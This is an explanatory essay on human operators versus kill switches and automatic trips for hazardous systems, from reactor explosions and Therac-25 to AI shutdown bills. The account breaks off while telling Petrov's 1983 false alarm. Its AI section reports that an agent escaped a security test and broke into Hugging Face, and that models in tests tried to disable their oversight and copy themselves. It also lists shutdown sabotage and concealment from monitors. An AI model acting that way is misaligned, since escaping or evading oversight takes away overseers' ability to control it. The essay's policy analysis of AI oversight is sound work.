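# Can trained operators replace kill switches? Human oversight and shutdown controls for hazardous systems

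## Operators, automatic trips and kill switches: what each does

Reactors, aircraft, chemical plants, trains, radiotherapy machines, weapons and now AI systems can all do serious harm when something goes wrong. The two main safeguards are trained operators and shutdown controls. Operators run or supervise the system and can act on it while it works. Shutdown controls are technical means of stopping a system or cutting off a dangerous function. A kill switch is a shutdown control that a person triggers. An automatic trip acts by itself when a measured value, such as temperature, crosses a set limit. An interlock prevents a dangerous action unless stated conditions hold; for example, a microwave oven will not run with its door open. Most hazardous systems have some mixture of these safeguards, and engineers, regulators and operators disagree about the right mixture. The underlying question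 is how far training and supervision can replace a shutdown control or make up for a weak one.

### One reactor, three guards

An overheating chemical reactor shows the differences. A batch reactor is a closed vessel in which a plant heats a set quantity of ingredients until they react, and many such reactions give off heat. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), the heat the reaction produces grows exponentially as the temperature rises, while the heat the cooling system removes grows only linearly. Suppose both start at 100 units, and each 10-degree rise doubles the heat produced but adds only 20 units to the heat removed. After a 30-degree rise, the reaction produces 800 units and the cooling system removes 160. Chemists call this uncontrolled heating thermal runaway. Pressure rises with the temperature, and the vessel may burst.

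A plant could guard such a reactor in three ways. It could train an operator to watch the gauges and follow a written procedure for shutting off the steam at a certain temperature, opening the cooling water, and clearing the building if the readings keep climbing. It could give the operator a red button that, with one press, cuts the heat and floods the vessel with something that quenches the reaction. Or it could wire the same valves to a temperature sensor, so that they move at a set limit whether or not anyone is in the room.

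Any shutdown has four steps. Someone or something has to detect a change, diagnose what the change means, decide whether to stop, and act.

| Guard | Detect | Diagnose | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator with a procedure | Operator | Operator | Operator, with the procedure as a guide | Operator, valve by valve |
| Kill switch | Operator | Operator | Operator | Device, once the operator presses the button |
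| Automatic trip | Sensor | Engineers, in advance, when they choose what to measure | Engineers, in advance, when they set the limit | Device |

The row for the kill switch is almost the same as the row above it, because the button speeds up only the last step and leaves the other three unchanged. A kill switch therefore can't replace an operator, since someone still has to judge when to press it. If a plant installs a button and then cuts back on training, its operators can act quickly, but there may be nobody fit to judge when they should. An automatic trip does take that judgement away from the operator, but people still have to make it months or years earlier, at a desk, about situations they have to imagine.

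The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses nearly the same four steps to estimate how often people fail at safety tasks. Its *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, divides a human action into detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action execution, and adds coordination when several teams must work together. Failure at any one of these generally causes the whole task to fail.

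### Eighteen minutes in Louisville

On November 12, 2024, a reactor exploded at a caramel colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, killing two workers. *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes the last eighteen minutes in detail. At 2:39 p.m. the valve that let gas out of the reactor closed when it should not have. A minute later the plant's control computer commanded it to open fully, but it stayed shut, although its actuator was designed to fail open. Steam kept heating the reactor until 2:47 because the temperature had not yet reached its set point. The computer then shut off the steam and turned on the cooling water, but the temperature and pressure kept rising.

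The operators saw the problem in the readings from a control room 40 feet from the reactor, but they could not diagnose it. They had never seen readings like these, and the plant's staff did not know that the sugar in the recipe could decompose so violently. At 2:53 a technician went up with a wrench and tried to force the valve open. At 2:54 the pressure reached 75 pounds per square inch, the limit at which the plant's rules required staff to pull the fire alarm and get out. The plant had set no alarm to sound at that limit. Key staff knew neither the limit nor what they had to do when the reactor passed it, so they kept troubleshooting, and about three and a half minutes later the reactor burst.

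The automatic equipment did no better than the operators. The emergency relief valve opened at 75 pounds per square inch, as designed, but could not let the gas out fast enough. The CSB concluded that the relief system needed to be four times larger. A trip set at the plant's own pressure limit would have acted at 2:54, after seven minutes of cooling water had failed to hold the reaction. In 2012, the company had run tests on a different recipe that showed a similar reaction, and it had enlarged the relief valves on two other reactors. When it installed this one in 2021, nobody working on the design knew about those tests. The operators did not know about the hazard either, and a better shutdown control or a faster response would not have given either group that knowledge.

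Operators may also have very little time to act. At T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, in 2007, a reactor exploded about ten minutes after the operators reported a cooling problem, killing four people. The company was making its 175th batch of the same product. CSB (2009) found that the two owners, who had degrees in chemistry and chemical engineering, probably did not know that a runaway reaction could happen or what it would do.

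Some plants leave all four steps uncovered. *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories* describes a dye reactor with no temperature or pressure alarms, no automatic shutdown and no way to dump or quench its contents. The operators worked from vague batch sheets, and nobody had trained them or their supervisors for a runaway reaction.

### The same steps with an AI agent

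An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself. For example, an agent that runs commands on a company's server to delete old files could wipe the customer database with one wrong command. Designers have three common ways to have a person oversee such an agent.

With a human in the loop, the agent cannot take certain actions until a person approves them. For example, if the agent proposes a deletion, the command waits until the person accepts or refuses it. The person does not have to do most of the detecting, because the system automatically shows them every command that someone has listed as risky. They still have to diagnose any problem and decide whether to allow the command.

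With a human on the loop, the agent runs its commands while a person watches and can step in. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, makes the same distinction between a person who approves the output and one who monitors and can intervene. The person on the loop also has to detect problems at whatever speed the agent works.

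With a stop-by-default control, the agent halts unless a person regularly confirms that it may continue, for example every fifteen minutes. The pedal that train drivers have to keep pressing works on the same principle.

If the person overseeing an agent is away, a human-in-the-loop system holds the risky command until they return. A human-on-the-loop system lets the agent keep deleting, while a stop-by-default system lets it continue for at most fifteen minutes before halting it.

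Agents can have trips and interlocks too. A monitoring program that ends the session after a hundred deletions in a minute is an automatic trip. A user account without permission to touch the database is an interlock. CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, combines several controls: a switch with which the user or operator can turn the AI component off, human approval before critical actions, a built-in guard that lets the component run only under predefined conditions, and a fallback that returns the system to its earlier state. With a good backup to return to, a late shutdown does far less damage, although a backup can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

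A person who can see a proposed change and refuse it may still be unable to judge what it will do, a weakness of approval that the lunch example does not show. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that designers sometimes include a person only to meet a formal requirement, without building the system to make use of that person's judgement. They also doubt that anyone can usefully supervise AI-written code changes to complex systems in real time, because even a system's developers often do not understand what a change will do.

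Stop by default makes a different assumption, that halting is safe. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that pulls over after a fault and waits for instructions. This works with a passenger inside but may not on a delivery run, when no one is there to notice. At the Dagstuhl seminar, a working group on driverless cars asked whether a vehicle has a "safe state" and whether anyone can always force it into one. The reactor is a hard case because cutting the steam does not stop a reaction that makes its own heat. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may also leave a worse mess than one that finishes.

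### Oversight, control and what an overseer needs

Oversight means watching what a system does, while control means being able to change what happens. Someone who can read an agent's log but cannot stop the agent has oversight without control. Manheim and Homewood make roughly this distinction, borrowing from research on company boards, in which control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". They point out that oversight meant to prevent a harm ultimately depends on some form of control. Many researchers, however, count the authority to intervene as part of oversight, so a rule that requires "human oversight" may or may not require a working stop button, depending on who wrote it.

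Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, use the broader sense and ask when oversight actually lowers risk. They set four conditions and hold that an overseer needs every one of them:

- Causal power. The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work turns the overseer into a spectator, and so does an override that stays available for only a split second.
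- Epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and to know what would reduce it. The Louisville crew had the readings in front of them and lacked this.
- Self-control. The overseer can choose a course of action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues imagine a job watching over a fleet of driverless vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The button works, the screens show everything, and nobody is really looking.
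- Fitting intentions. The overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software could use the override to do harm, with full power, full knowledge and complete self-control.

The conditions map fairly neatly onto the four steps. Detecting and diagnosing need epistemic access, and acting needs causal power. Self-control and fitting intentions determine whether a person who could stop the system will do so. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), whose framework grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, describes oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. It turns the conditions into questions that a company could ask about its overseers. Do they have the right information? Can they pick out the signals that matter and read them correctly? Can they act, and is there an intervention that would work in the circumstances?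 The paper warns that bad design can produce an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder an overseer, from stop buttons to exhaustion, and training is the only one they credit with helping on all four conditions. This counts in favour of trained people, but they reach it by argument rather than measurement, and training cannot repair a broken stop button. Langer and colleagues report a similar view from the seminar, where one working group classed training as something oversight needs to be effective, not as a form of oversight.

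Sterz and colleagues also deliberately set no thresholds for the four conditions, because overseeing a factory robot and overseeing an admissions tool require different amounts of knowledge and power. A plant manager choosing between a training course and an automatic trip needs a more quantitative standard.

### Two ways of counting failure

Engineers measure a device's reliability by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safeguard does not work when it is called on. A hypothetical trip with a probability of 0.01 would fail about once in every hundred times the reactor overheated. The measure leaves out spurious trips, which are shutdowns that happen when there is no danger. These cost money and try people's patience. The measure also assumes that the designers defined the safeguard's job correctly. The relief valve in Louisville, for example, worked by a narrow count because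 it opened on demand.

For people, the counterpart is the human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a given task under given conditions. Suppose it is 0.1, again an invented figure, for an operator who has to notice the overheating, understand it and press the button within ten minutes. The operator would then fail in about ten of every hundred attempts. The estimate depends heavily on the conditions, so the same operator would have a quite different figure if given an hour. In the NRC method, analysts adjust their estimates for twenty factors, including training, staffing and procedures, and separately calculate the chance that people need more time than they have.

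A reliability figure for a kill switch must cover both the device and the person who presses it. Even a perfectly wired switch cannot protect the reactor more often than someone presses it in time, so a figure for the device alone overstates the protection. When several safeguards cover the same hazard, engineers can multiply their failure probabilities only if the safeguards fail independently. They did not in Louisville, where the crew, the cooling and the relief valve all failed because of the same missing fact.

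### Where the positions part

People who prioritise engineered controls argue that some dangers develop too fast for human judgement, so a device must stop the system regardless of what anyone does. Those who prioritise trained operators argue that designers cannot foresee every failure, so safety depends on someone who understands the system and can handle the unexpected. Advocates of layered protection argue that people and devices tend to fail in different ways, so a hazardous system should have both, each placed to catch what the other misses.

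Much of the quarrel comes down to questions of fact:

- How reliably do operators detect, diagnose and act when they have only minutes?
- Do supervisors stay alert when the system almost never fails, or do they slide into automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking other evidence?
- How much of this can training change?
- Do people who have the power to stop a system use it, when stopping is expensive and they may turn out to be wrong?
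- Do shutdown controls work when people need them?

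## The case for engineered shutdown controls

Many safety engineers and accident investigators put engineered controls first, and since the summer of 2026 some American legislators have argued something similar about AI. The argument has three parts:

- People fail at safety tasks at a rate that training can lower but can't bring near zero, and they fail more often when they are tired, distracted or short of time.
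- A device can act faster than a person. A plant can test it on a schedule, and it works the same whether the operator is alert or asleep.
- So where the harm would be grave and an instrument can measure the danger, a device should stop the system without waiting for anyone to notice.

A shutdown valve may sit idle for years and seize up without anyone knowing, but regular testing reduces the chance that it will fail when needed. Suppose such hidden faults arise at a rate of λ per year and the plant tests the valve every T years, repairing any fault it finds. A fault will on average have gone unnoticed for half the interval between tests, so the probability that the valve fails on demand is about λT/2. For a hypothetical valve that develops a hidden fault once in fifty years, λ is 0.02, and this probability is about 0.01 with yearly tests and 0.0008 with monthly tests. The formula assumes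 that the test finds every fault and that the technician puts the valve back properly, but even so, the plant can improve reliability by testing more often. Plants have no method quite like this for operators, because someone who passed a simulator test in March may be ill, exhausted or looking at a phone in September.

The argument covers only dangers that show up in something an instrument can measure, such as temperature, speed or position, because engineers can't design a trip to respond to a vague sense that something is wrong.

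### Why training ranks below engineering

Occupational safety has a standard ranking of protections, the hierarchy of controls. The version that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) publishes has five levels, from the most effective to the least. Applied to the overheating reactor, they look like this:

1. Elimination removes the hazard. The company stops making the product.
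2. Substitution replaces the hazard with a smaller one. The chemists find a recipe that gives off less heat.
3. Engineering controls block the hazard or keep it away from people. The plant fits an automatic trip, an interlock or a larger relief valve.
4. Administrative controls change how people work. Training belongs here, along with written procedures, warning signs and limits on shift length.
5. Personal protective equipment, such as a face shield, is the last resort.

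Training ranks fourth because it works only if each worker does the right thing every time, and employers have to keep renewing it as people forget and leave. A guard over a saw blade, by contrast, protects a new employee from the first morning. According to NIOSH's guidance, the best engineering controls are part of the original design, need very little input from the user, and prevent users from tampering with them.

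A kill switch does poorly by that standard because somebody still has to decide to press it. It belongs between the third and fourth levels, so the case for engineered controls is much stronger for trips and interlocks than for kill switches.

The hierarchy of controls is a rule of thumb for which controls to consider first. It doesn't give a failure rate for each level, and a neglected interlock can easily be less reliable than a good crew. Engineering controls also need administrative ones to keep working, because people have to test the valves.

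### Therac-25: taking the interlocks out

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from the effects. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The machine treated shallow tumours with a weak beam of electrons, which magnets spread across the treatment area. For deep tumours, it fired a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target, which converted the electrons into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The great danger was that the strong beam might come on without the target in place.

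The Therac-20, an earlier model, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against that combination. They kept the beam off if the parts were in the wrong place, whatever the computer commanded. AECL replaced many of these interlocks with software checks in the Therac-25.

In March 1986 an operator of a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she wanted "e" for electrons. She noticed and corrected the entry, and she was practised enough to finish within the eight seconds the machine took to set its magnets. Because of a software bug, an edit made in that time changed only some of the settings. The machine fired, stopped, and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading that suggested an underdose. Therac-25s stopped so often over minor faults that operators were used to pressing a key to proceed, and she pressed it. The intercom was broken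 and nobody had plugged in the video monitor, so she could not tell that the first shot had burned the patient. He was trying to get up when the second hit him. Leveson and Turner put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, against a prescription of 180, and he died five months later. In April the same fault gave a second patient at the hospital a fatal overdose.

The best evidence for engineered shutdown controls comes from the Therac-20, the older machine. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found the same bug in its software. Students there had been triggering the bug for some time with their unusual typing, which blew fuses and tripped breakers, but the hardware stopped the beam each time. Operators made typing errors on both machines, but only the Therac-25, which lacked the hardware interlocks, killed patients.

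Correcting the bug would not have prevented the January 1987 overdose in Yakima, Washington, which came from a different programming error that nobody had known about. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, but it left out programming errors. The eventual repair plan added independent hardware, including a circuit that could cut the beam after a single bad pulse.

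The software checks that failed were also a kind of engineered control, so the case supports using devices that are independent of the thing they guard, which is a narrower claim than that devices work better than people. People also found the fault. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, but the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked out the sequence of keystrokes that triggered it with the operator's help.

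### Chatsworth: a red signal and a phone

On the afternoon of September 12, 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, ran onto a stretch of single track and hit a Union Pacific freight train head-on. Twenty-five people died, including the train's engineer (its driver), and 102 injured passengers went to hospital. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2010 that the engineer had been texting while he drove. He sent his last message 22 seconds before the collision and did not brake.

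More training would probably not have helped the engineer. He was qualified, he knew what a red signal meant, and his employer banned phones in the cab and had already spoken to him about using one. The NTSB gave his texting as the probable cause. It listed the lack of positive train control, an automatic system that would have stopped his train short of the signal, as a contributing factor.

With positive train control, a computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position and speed, usually by satellite. Trackside equipment radios it the state of the signals and switches ahead, and the computer continuously calculates the train's stopping distance. If the train gets too close to a red signal for its speed, the computer warns the engineer, then applies the brakes if the engineer doesn't respond. It takes over only in that case, so a competent engineer stays in charge of the train nearly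 all the time.

The NTSB had been recommending a system like positive train control since 1970, after a collision in Darien, Connecticut. The Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008 became law five weeks after the Chatsworth collision. It required positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or the most poisonous cargoes. The railways were not ready, so Congress extended the deadline to 2018, or 2020 for railways that met certain conditions. In December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration announced that the system was working on all 57,536 miles of route where the law required it.

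Cost explains much of the delay. When the Railroad Administration wrote its rule in 2010, it estimated that the system would cost about twenty times as much as its safety benefits were worth over twenty years, but Congress had required it to issue the rule. By the agency's figures, the railways paid a great deal for each life saved. Anyone who argues that a device should stop the system wherever harm is grave has to say how much they would pay.

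### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a limit

Knight Capital was one of the largest stock traders in the United States. On August 1, 2012, its order-routing program malfunctioned when the market opened at 9:30, and the staff took about 45 minutes to stop it. The firm lost more than $460 million. This account follows the order that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued against the firm in October 2013.

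Knight had been installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held a trading function the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched it on. The function was supposed to break a customer's order into smaller ones and stop when it had filled the total. Years earlier, engineers had moved the part that kept count, so it never stopped. The program turned 212 customer orders into over four million trades in 154 stocks.

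The professionals on duty tried to stop it, but they had no procedure for such an emergency and looked for the cause while the program went on trading. They guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. This activated the old function on those servers too, and the losses grew faster. Before the market opened, the system had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody had set these up as alarms or acted on them.

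The Knight account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the firm had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. In 45 minutes, the program built up positions of roughly $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. That averages about $2.5 million a second, so if the pace was roughly even, an automatic block at the account's limit would have acted within about a second of the first bad trades.

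An SEC rule already required brokers to have automatic controls that stop orders beyond a preset amount of capital, and the commission fined Knight $12 million for violating it. A kill switch might also have helped if someone had been ready to use it in the first minute and to accept that the firm would stop serving customers while staff looked for the fault.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A device can easily read a turntable's position, a signal's colour or the size of a trading account. It is much harder to say what a device should measure in an AI system, and the main proposal in Congress mostly leaves that judgement to people. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the government order them to do so. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel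 Moran, a Texas Republican.

Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced a bill to require AI kill switches on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had escaped a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors say that no current rule requires developers to keep a working means of intervening when a system misbehaves. Hamza Chaudhry, who supports the bill, argues in the same announcement that frontier systems are close to running cyberattacks faster than people can follow. He adds that in controlled tests, advanced models have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves elsewhere. Railway engineers never had to protect brakes against interference from the train itself.

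Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, compares an AI kill switch to those on factories, subways, power grids and jet skis. The jet ski fits the engineers' argument best, because its kill cord cuts the engine when the rider falls off, without anyone having to decide. Lieu also argues that officials need a procedure in advance, because "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." In June the Commerce Department used an export control order to force Anthropic's two most powerful models offline, and he complains that officials had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

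The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security write rules within 90 days of enactment. Under them a company would have to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop inference, meaning the running of the model to produce output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department identifies as a risk;
- shut the system down.

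When it writes the rules, the department must consider asking for graduated measures that match the severity and urgency of the risk. A company might slow the model down, reduce its computing power, disable one capability, suspend the system or shut it off. It might also move whatever depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Both requirements account for the harm that an abrupt halt can cause.

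Only very large systems and companies fall under the bill. The computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must offer the system to others, and it must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Four kinds of event count as a covered incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down, or interference with one;
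- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

Two of the four therefore concern the shutdown control itself, and three of them can occur before anyone is hurt.

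Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that such an incident has happened, the Secretary may order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company must comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it has complied, which the department then verifies. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in effect in the meantime. Violations of the emergency provisions cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

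The bill requires little compared with the engineering cases. It mandates a kill switch but no automatic trip. A company could use its own switch at once, but it has 15 days to report an incident to the government. Knight Capital's disaster lasted 45 minutes, and a report two weeks later would have met that deadline.

The bill also does not require anyone to test the switch before an emergency, although scheduled testing is a large part of why a device is more dependable than a person. If a technical defect puts a company out of compliance, the bill does not count this as a violation as long as the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This exception could well cover a switch that turns out not to work.

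The bill does not require a company to train the people who would use the switch, to keep someone on duty who is authorized to use it, or to rehearse a shutdown. Within 180 days, the department would have to publish shutdown standards, which could cover training but would be voluntary. The lack of a training requirement matters more here than it would in a law that mandated automatic trips, because the bill leaves nearly all the judgement to people.

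The bill might not cover the breach that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a covered incident must happen outside structured testing, and a covered system must be one the company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the bill defines red-teaming, the adversarial testing it exempts, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agent got out. It would still be unclear whether an unreleased model counts as a covered system.

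In late November 2026 the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats in January. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18, which will give him more say over the agenda if the bill has to wait.

### California's order and recommendations

On September 18, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which told the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by November 16. These were to include a kill switch for frontier models, the most capable ones, with an independent organisation verifying "on an ongoing basis" that it works. The order itself did not require anyone to install a switch. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that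 the idea came from a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Ongoing verification is much closer to what a safety engineer would ask for than a requirement merely to have the capability. Newsom appointed four outside experts to advise the agency. In *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), one of them, former White House chief digital officer Jason Goldman, counted "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in the field.

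The governor released the recommendations on November 18. His office's summary, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists three that relate to shutdown. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing a dangerous model and shutting it down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors, which in the hierarchy is closer to limiting the hazard than to guarding against it.

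Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state could use its power only after a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut a model down. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, while the federal bill would keep it at 15 days. The state might also assign evaluations to auditors itself, instead of letting companies choose and hire their own. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told a state senate hearing that auditors feel a soft pressure to stay on good terms with the companies.

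None of this is law yet. California's legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will move quickly with them to enact "real shutdown authority", Lost Coast Outpost reports. Congress could still limit state legislation through a second federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. One of its sponsors released a summary on November 19 of a version that would instead let more protective state laws stand, but no revised text had followed by the end of the month. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that current proposals concentrate on who may order a stop and neglect how anyone would carry it out.

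## The case for trained people

People who put trained operators first argue that an automatic trip may do nothing, or make things worse, when a problem develops in a way its designers did not foresee. A trip responds to one or a few measurements, while an operator can combine a gauge reading with an odd smell, the fact that a contractor worked on that pipe yesterday, and the knowledge that the gauge tends to stick. On this view, a plant stays safe because skilled people keep noticing and correcting small deviations, and it should give them the authority to do so.

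Two schools of research support the argument. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later reduced the findings to five habits. Staff treat small failures as warnings, distrust simple explanations, pay attention to how the work is being done, prepare to recover from surprises, and let whoever knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank.

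Resilience engineering, which Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and others founded in the 2000s, studies why things go right on an ordinary day. Hollnagel argues that they go right because workers constantly adjust what they do, since written procedures never quite fit the job. Woods adds that every system eventually faces a situation it was not designed for, and then survives only if people can adapt the resources they have. A device or rule that leaves workers no room to adjust may therefore remove whatever was preventing accidents.

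Operators' freedom to adjust is of little use if they don't understand the hazards. The crew in Louisville improvised with a wrench, but it didn't help because nobody had taught them how dangerous the sugar could be. The case for trained people therefore depends on how an organisation makes them competent and keeps them competent.

### On the flight deck

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, described what they saw aboard US Navy aircraft carriers. Serious accidents would seem likely there, because jets land on a short, moving deck among fuel and bombs, many of the crew are about twenty, and almost all of them leave within about forty months.

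The Navy copes by training constantly. Shore schools teach only the basics. Before a deployment, the crew spends weeks handling single aircraft, then gradually adds more. Nearly everyone aboard is learning one job while teaching another, and Rochlin and colleagues call the ship "one gigantic school". They even think the turnover helps, since newcomers keep questioning old habits and nobody gets too comfortable. One carrier lost two weeks of this preparation to a budget cut and had to finish training during a demanding exercise. The crew managed, but the researchers thought the risks were visibly higher.

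Cross-checking is easiest to see in the arresting gear, the cables and braking engines that stop a landing jet. Crews must set four engines for the weight of each aircraft. A setting that is too heavy can tear out the plane's hook, and one that is too light may let the plane roll off the end of the deck. Separate teams in separate compartments set the engines by hand. Others repeat the settings at two more stations, and up to a dozen people may be listening on the same circuit. Experienced listeners mostly ignore the chatter until something breaks the pattern.

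By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had taken 250,000 landings, which meant about a million settings, without a recorded setting error that cost an aircraft. Veterans guessed that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors in twenty years, from which the researchers estimated a rate of about one in a million. The estimate rests on memory, and nobody logged the errors that someone caught in time. It also measures the reliability of the group, which can be far higher than that of any member. If a sailor gets one setting in a thousand wrong, two checkers each miss one error in thirty, and their mistakes are independent, about one setting in a million will end up wrong.

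Unusually, even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck also has the authority, and the duty, to suspend flight operations immediately if something looks dangerous. Superiors may criticise the decision afterwards, but they don't punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one for being right. In effect, everyone on the deck has a kill switch, because events move too fast for a request to go up the chain of command.

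### Rickover's reactor operators

The Berkeley researchers did not study the reactors below decks, as Soule, in *HRO 15a Beyond Weick and Sutcliffe*, a practitioner's essay, points out. The best account of how the Navy trained its reactor crews comes from the admiral in charge. Rickover (1979), in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, testified to a House subcommittee two months after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His programme worked like this:

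1. Selection. Officers needed good grades in mathematics and science, then faced interviews with senior staff and with Rickover himself. He turned down candidates who could pass the course if he doubted they could take charge of a reactor under pressure. Frequent traffic violations could keep someone out.
2. School. Students spent six months and about 700 classroom hours on theory. They sat an examination roughly every ten days, with no multiple-choice questions.
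3. A real reactor. For another six months they worked at a land-based plant, where they traced its systems by hand and drew them from memory. Each collected about a thousand instructors' signatures. An officer then ran a watch in front of three examiners and faced an oral board of four, any one of whom could fail him.
4. The ship. An officer qualified again on his own vessel, usually in three to six months. To stay on the list he had to stand at least two four-hour watches a month. Everyone requalified completely every two years, because Rickover held that knowledge fades however often a person stands watch.
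5. Drills. Crews rehearsed emergencies, sometimes without warning, while monitors corrected mistakes on the spot. Rickover warned that a badly run drill only teaches people the wrong response.

About 12 percent of officers and 20 percent of enlisted sailors failed academically during the first year. Rickover did not let beginners learn on simulators because he thought they would come to expect mistakes to have no consequences. Captains had to report every malfunction and departure from procedure to him, and he read each report. Inspectors sat in on watches, particularly at night, for at least two hours so that the crew would forget they were there.

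By then the ships had run for more than 1,800 reactor-years, and Rickover testified that no naval reactor had ever had an accident. He was hardly a neutral witness, since he was describing his own programme. Even with no accidents, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 600 reactor-years at 95 percent confidence, because the upper limit for an event that has not happened in *n* independent trials is about 3/*n*. The record also covers only reactor accidents, so it leaves out the loss of two American nuclear submarines, *Thresher* and *Scorpion*, which sank in the 1960s with everyone aboard.

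Rickover distrusted automation, and in his plants "reliance is primarily placed on direct operator control". But he also insisted that the reactor be designed to absorb ordinary disturbances without immediate action from anyone, which gave operators time to respond. Operators had to follow written procedures strictly rather than improvise, and they studied theory so that they would understand the reason for each step.

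That is quite different from Hollnagel's view of procedures, and the difference seems to come from the kind of work involved. Rickover's engineers understood their reactor well enough to write down what to do in most emergencies. Rochlin and colleagues found that probably no single person on a carrier's deck knew all the tasks and how they fitted together, so the crew had to work much of it out between them.

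### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the satellite system indicated that American missiles were on their way. The alarm came at a bad time because the United States was planning to deploy new missiles in Europe, as Forden, Podvig and Postol recount in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). Petrov called army headquarters and reported a malfunction, then waited 23 minutes to find out whether he was right.

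The alarm was false. A satellite had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for a launch, and the program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed, according to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster. Petrov doubted the alarm because it showed only five missiles, an unlikely way to start a nuclear war, and because ground radar had not confirmed them, according to Russia Matters, a Harvard website.

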